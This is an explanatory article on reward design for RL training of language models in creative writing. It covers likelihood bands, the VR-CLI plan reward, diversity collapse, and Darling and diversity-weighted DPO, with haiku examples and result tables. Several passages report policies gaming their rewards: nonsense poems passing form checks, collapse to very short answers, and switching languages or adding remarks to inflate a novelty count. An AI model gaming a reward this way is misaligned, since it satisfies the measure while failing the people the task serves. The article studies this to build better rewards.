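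GRPO magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If every poem in a group passes the form check and half are inside the band, a bonus of only 0.1 produces advantages of +1 and −1. This may be why the researchers could vary the bonus from 0.001 to 1 and still preserve quality. But while some poems in the group still fail, a nonsense poem that passes can have a positive advantage.

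Removing either limit shows its effect. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Prompts with all constraints met | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Form only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Form plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Band without its lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
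| Band without its upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Full band | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model went back to very short answers. Without the upper limit, its answers grew longer and worse, though less so than with the unlimited bonus. The exact position of the limits mattered little. Quality stayed at about 4.0 when the researchers estimated the limits from eight answers each and made the band slightly wider or narrower.

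### What the band costs

Quality stayed about the same partly because the model improved less at meeting constraints than it did with form-only training. Across five model settings, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose from 27.0% to 34.6%, less than half the gain from form-only training. Average quality was 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51.

Some of the missing gain was worth little, because answers like "config" count as successes on IFBench. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two models' answers to the same prompts, it preferred the model trained with the band 1,065 times and the form-only model 222 times, with 213 ties.

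A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for the band. The setting that preserved Qwen3-1.7B's quality left its constraint score almost unchanged, while the band raised that score by 6.6 points. One likely reason is that the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's attempts at the constraint, while the band uses only the request. The band also worked without a KL penalty.

Yoon and colleagues also compared the band with judges. They gave the same 0.1 bonus to answers that a judge scored above its own average. The judge was either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

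| Model and reward | Prompts with all constraints met | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, band | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, itself as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, band | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, itself as judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

The larger judge produced the best quality ratings for both models, and the band did best on constraints. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same instructions as the final evaluation. The band also did best on all nine further scores from tests with written criteria for Tülu 3, and on six of them for Qwen3-4B. This is a strong result for a method that adds only one pass through a model already in memory. But a better judge than Qwen3-30B-A3B might have beaten the band, and these were general requests,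 where a likely answer is often a good one.

### Does likelihood penalise originality?

In a poem, the most likely word may be the least interesting. The band partly allows for this by giving no bonus to the most predictable texts. A surprising poem that passes the form check also loses only the bonus and still earns its full form reward. But once nearly every poem passes, the bonus is the only remaining difference between their rewards, and GRPO then trains the model away from surprising poems.

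A single unlikely word changes the average most in short works. The heron haiku has thirteen words with an average log-probability of −2.3. If the poet replaces a word of average likelihood with one that has a probability of one in ten thousand, the average falls by 6.9/13 ≈ 0.53, to about −2.83. That is just outside the example band, so the poem loses its bonus. In a 300-word story, the same change would lower the average by 0.02.

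Some creative expressions in Saakyan and colleagues' study used ordinary words, and others used unusual ones. A likelihood band would make the unusually worded expressions rarer without affecting the rest.

The reward also contains nothing to make the writing better than before, because both limits of the band come from the old model's own answers. Yoon and colleagues wanted to preserve quality, and the ratings suggest that they did. A developer who wants better poems could instead base the limits on how likely published haiku by human poets are under the reference model. If good poets are less predictable than the model, the band would move down and allow bolder words. It would also allow more nonsense, since a bold word and a random one can have the same likelihood score.

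### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, base the reward on the likelihood of a real author's text instead of the policy's own text. In their method, VR-CLI, the policy writes a plan for the next chapter of a novel and earns a reward if the plan makes the real next chapter easier to predict.

They collected 30 books published in or after 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each chapter, the policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what comes next. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then calculates the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. The improvement is

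I = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, for example, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward depends on the size of the improvement:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The thresholds are low because a plan can help only a little in predicting an author's exact words. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict.

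The policy can't raise this reward by repeating itself, because the author's chapter is fixed. It also can't copy the chapter, because the chapter isn't in its input. The frozen model writes the story from the plan, so training doesn't change that model's prose style.

The researchers asked people with jobs in creative writing to compare chapters from four unseen books. They preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on the untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 comparisons, some of them ties. The percentages are consistent with 13 wins out of 17 and 11 out of 17, and the second result could easily be due to chance. The test therefore supports combining planning with training, but gives little evidence that training itself helped. In early tests, readers almost always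 preferred the real chapter to any of the models' chapters.

The reward also correlated weakly with readers' choices (rank correlation 0.33 over 60 comparisons), but it needs no preference labels.

VR-CLI treats originality differently from a likelihood band. If an author does something surprising, the chapter is hard to predict without a plan, so a plan that anticipates the surprise can receive a large reward. Readers preferred the trained model over the version without a plan most strongly on creativity, at 81.2%. But a plan for an equally good twist that the author didn't choose receives little or no reward. Since the policy has no information about which twist the author chose, the safest plan is still the most probable one.

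The method has no form check because, during training, the frozen model only scores the real chapter and never writes a new one that a program could check. To add a check for haiku, a developer could also have the frozen model write a poem from each plan, count its syllables with a program, and multiply the result of that check by the reward for predicting a published haiku on the same subject. But a haiku has so few words that one lucky guess in the plan could determine the reward.

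## How can training keep creative outputs varied?

Apart from the novelty filters for chess puzzles, none of the rewards so far depends on how much a policy's works differ from one another. A policy can therefore score best by finding one excellent haiku and writing it every time. If a judge gives that haiku 9 out of 10, eight copies average 9, while eight different haiku that score between 7 and 9 average less. If the subject has little effect on the judge's score, the policy can even write the same haiku for every request. GRPO can't then correct the repetition, because identical rewards provide no learning signal.

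The narrowing starts well before that point, even among equally good poems. Suppose 60% of a policy's haiku show the heron standing still, 20% show it taking off, and 20% fail the form check. If each pass receives a reward of 1 and each failure 0, the mean reward is 0.8, and both kinds of passing haiku are 0.2 above it. But the policy writes the still heron three times as often, so that kind of poem gets three times the reinforcement. In a simple model where the policy has one adjustable score for each kind of poem, every update pushes the odds of a still heron over a flying one further above 3 to 1.

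Rare kinds of poem also disappear by chance. If the policy writes a certain kind 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no example of it (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and training on those groups can reinforce only other kinds. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning problems, where probability often concentrates on the solutions the policy found first.

### Three kinds of variety

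Someone who asks for ten haiku about a heron wants variety within one prompt. Variety across prompts means that haiku about herons, income tax and autumn don't all end by mentioning silence. Novelty is how different a poem is from existing works, such as published haiku.

A policy can have one of these without the others. If it writes the same ten stock plots for every prompt, its stories vary within each prompt but not across prompts, and none is new. Each GRPO group contains outputs for a single prompt, so most training methods reward only variety within a prompt. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies a response's quality by its distance from the rest of the group and, optionally, by its distance from a fixed set of reference texts. This last factor would reward novelty if the reference texts were published haiku, or variety across prompts if they were the model's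 own haiku on other subjects.

### Three herons

Here are the earlier haiku and two others.

> **A.** Grey heron standing. / The river moves around him. / He does not move yet.
>
> **B.** A tall bird, dead still / while water slides past its legs, / waiting out the stream.
>
> **C.** Grey heron standing / on the roof of the fish shop. / The owner looks up.

A and B share an idea, while C has a different one. One common measure of variety, distinct n-grams, divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of texts by the total number. A has 12 two-word runs and B has 14, with none in common, so A and B together score 26/26, or 100%. C has 13 and shares "grey heron" and "heron standing" with A, so A and C score 23/25, or 92%. The two texts with the same idea therefore score as more varied than the two with different ideas.

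Mean embedding distance applies semantic distance to whole texts instead of single words and averages it over all pairs in the set. Suppose the distances are 0.15 for A and B, 0.35 for A and C, and 0.40 for B and C. Their mean is 0.30, and A and B are now the closest pair. (These distances are invented, and real embeddings can also confuse wording with ideas.)

Distinct n-gram counts and embedding distance can move in opposite directions in real models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from the base version of OLMo 3 with stories from its fully trained reasoning version. A measure of distinct n-grams was higher in the trained model (0.80, up from 0.23), but the mean embedding distance was lower (0.20, down from 0.54). By another measure, 16 stories from the base model had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different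 stories, and 16 from the trained model had as much as about 2.6.

### How similar are current models' outputs?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the responses from one model had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

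These figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from the original study and found that answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two poems share an idea, although pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

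Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. Nobody knows how often people would choose the river, which is a very old metaphor. The researchers tried to find out, but suspected that most of their crowdsourced "human" answers came from language models.

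Other training stages can narrow a model's outputs more than reinforcement learning does. In OLMo 3's general instruction-following version, Karouzos and colleagues attribute a loss of 38% of the base model's semantic variety to fine-tuning on examples, 23% to preference training and only 5% to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, averaged over 15 tasks. When OLMo's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept nearly all its variety on stories, but the stories didn't improve, probably because the reward had nothing to do with stories.

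### Multiplying quality by distinctness

When the reward does measure general writing quality, reinforcement learning can narrow a model a lot. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, saw this with ordinary GRPO and designed a method called Darling to prevent it. A classifier trained on human labels decides whether two responses to a prompt are essentially the same. Each response's distinctness is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and the reward is

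quality × distinctness

Suppose a group contains the three heron poems and the nonsense haiku that began "Carbon the seven". The last three columns show each poem's reward minus the group's mean under three different reward functions.

| Haiku | Quality | Distinctness | Quality only | Distinctness only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2/3 | +0.21 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.80 | 2/3 | +0.21 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
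| C | 0.70 | 3/3 | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.25 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 3/3 | −0.54 | +0.17 | −0.40 |

Rewarding quality alone favours the repeated idea. If only distinctness is rewarded, nonsense scores as well as the fish shop, because random words differ from every sensible poem and there is an endless supply of them. Multiplying the two scores favours C and still discourages nonsense. Adding them would also work here, but if distinctness had more than about 3.2 times the weight of quality, the nonsense would score above the mean.

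A form check could be a third factor. It would then make sense to measure distinctness only among the poems that pass, as *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) does in a system for rewriting training data. Otherwise, a poem could look more unusual just because the rest of the group had failed.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary user prompts, using a reward model to score quality. This table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench (a test in which models give several answers to each prompt) and two measures of creative writing scored by judge models.

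| Model | Distinct answers | Distinct 4-grams | Arena-Hard win rate | EQ-Bench Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.28 | 93.9% | 7.1% | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 61.1% | 659 |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 68.8% | 905 |

Ordinary GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, but the share of distinct 4-grams barely changed. Darling preserved the variety and also improved quality. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of 4-grams that appeared in no other response, the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, the policy exploited that count by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

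Multiplying the two scores mattered less than expected, since adding them gave 5.23 distinct answers and about the same writing quality. Darling also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and this had a larger effect. The division magnifies small, noisy differences between reward-model scores, and when it was left in, Darling produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

The variety figures probably overstate Darling's variety somewhat, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier. No people rated the writing. One printed example shows a possible drawback. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning behind the choice. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named three different shops in four answers, but explained its choice at length every time.

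### Learning more from unusual winners

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of texts, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without sampling rollouts. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) adds variety by choosing the most unusual of the good responses as the preferred text, according to Li and colleagues. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) kept all the pairs but multiplied each pair's loss by the preferred text's deviation, which is its average distance from the other responses to the prompt.

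The three heron poems have deviations of 0.25, 0.275 and 0.375. Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations so that the smallest is 0 and they add up to the number of responses. Subtracting 0.25 and multiplying by 20 gives A, B and C weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The policy would learn five times as much from a pair that C won as from one that B won, and nothing from a pair that A won. Discarding A is a serious loss when there are only three poems, and the method did lower quality when there were at most four responses per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed the drop in quality but made the outputs somewhat less varied.

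The training data came from r/WritingPrompts. Five of the study's authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the new model's sets more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and more varied than ordinary DPO's in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%. They agreed almost perfectly on variety in the comparisons with GPT-4o (0.95) but very little in those with ordinary DPO (0.12). They read summaries of the stories, so their quality judgments are weak evidence about the prose.

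Some of the variety came from ignoring the prompt. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", GPT-4o wrote about three self-doubting royals and a nervous manager, while one of the new model's stories was about a child who goes diving and discovers that their family hunts marine spirits.

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight to four signals:

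weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

Diversity is the same deviation described earlier. Novelty is how much the spread of meanings among a text's words differs from what is usual for that prompt, surprise is perplexity, and quality is a reward model's score. Perplexity is much safer here than as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the weight applies only to texts that people wrote and raters preferred, so random words never enter the training data.

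In 320 blind comparisons of short texts, people generally found the model trained with the diversity, novelty and surprise signals more creative than the alternatives, including GPT-4o. Each of the 20 pairings of models had only about 16 comparisons. Adding the quality signal raised quality scores but lowered the other scores. The researchers also noticed that their models produced more toxic text, even when the prompt didn't encourage it.

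### People's ratings of variety

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewards variety in features that a reader could name. A judge model labels each story's genre, tone and style and lists its named characters and places. A story scores higher if its labels help spread its group of ten stories evenly over the categories, which for three tones would be a split of 3, 3 and 4. If nine stories are sombre and one is funny, each sombre story scores 0.17 for tone and the funny one scores 0.67. Names score higher if few other stories use them.

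The variety score counts only if a story is coherent and passes at least two of three tests: following the prompt, reaching an ending, and containing no commentary about itself. A random string fails, so it gets no reward for being unusual.

Reinforcement learning alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's average variety score from 0.38 to just 0.45, because it can reinforce only the kinds of story the model already samples. When the researchers trained the model on 18 million tokens of fiction before reinforcement learning, the score reached 0.71.

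Three people then rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison included Chung and colleagues' deviation-weighted DPO and a method from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The latter method rewards a group of responses for covering a wide range of meanings.

| Method | Quality, rated by people | Variety, rated by people | Mean embedding distance |
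|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 |
| Chung and colleagues | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |

Deviation-weighted DPO ranked first by embedding distance, but people rated its sets of stories almost as repetitive as those from the method with the smallest distance. Human stories for the same kind of prompts had a mean distance of 0.297, and the original Llama's had 0.125. Only 1.7% of the deviation-weighted DPO stories reached an ending in the automatic tests, and readers may not value variety much when the stories are broken. The developers of a rival method ran this retest, and they found much poorer quality than Chung and colleagues reported.

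When training rewards variety in only a few named features, outputs can still become more alike in others. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening became more uniform even under training designed to preserve variety. Similarly, a model rewarded for varying genre could write stories in nine different genres but open each one with a description of the weather.

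### Does variety cost quality?

Some loss of variety is an improvement, because a base model's variety includes many kinds of bad story that training doesn't need to preserve. OLMo 3's trained versions wrote more uniform stories than the base model, but a judge model preferred their stories in over 97% of comparisons.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests checkable constraints, 83% of the loss in variety remained, so removing failures couldn't explain most of it. The same comparison would be useful for haiku that pass the form check and that readers consider good.

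Darling's scores and the human ratings in Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's study suggest that training can add variety without lowering quality. But if a judge's scores were exactly right and a reader wanted only one poem, variety would lower the average quality, because every poem other than the best would score lower. A policy that alternates between a haiku that scores 9 and one that scores 8.5 averages 8.75, while a policy that always writes the better haiku averages 9.

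That loss may exist only in the average score, because readers' tastes differ. Some readers would prefer a poem other than the most popular one, and a policy that can write several poems lets each reader choose.
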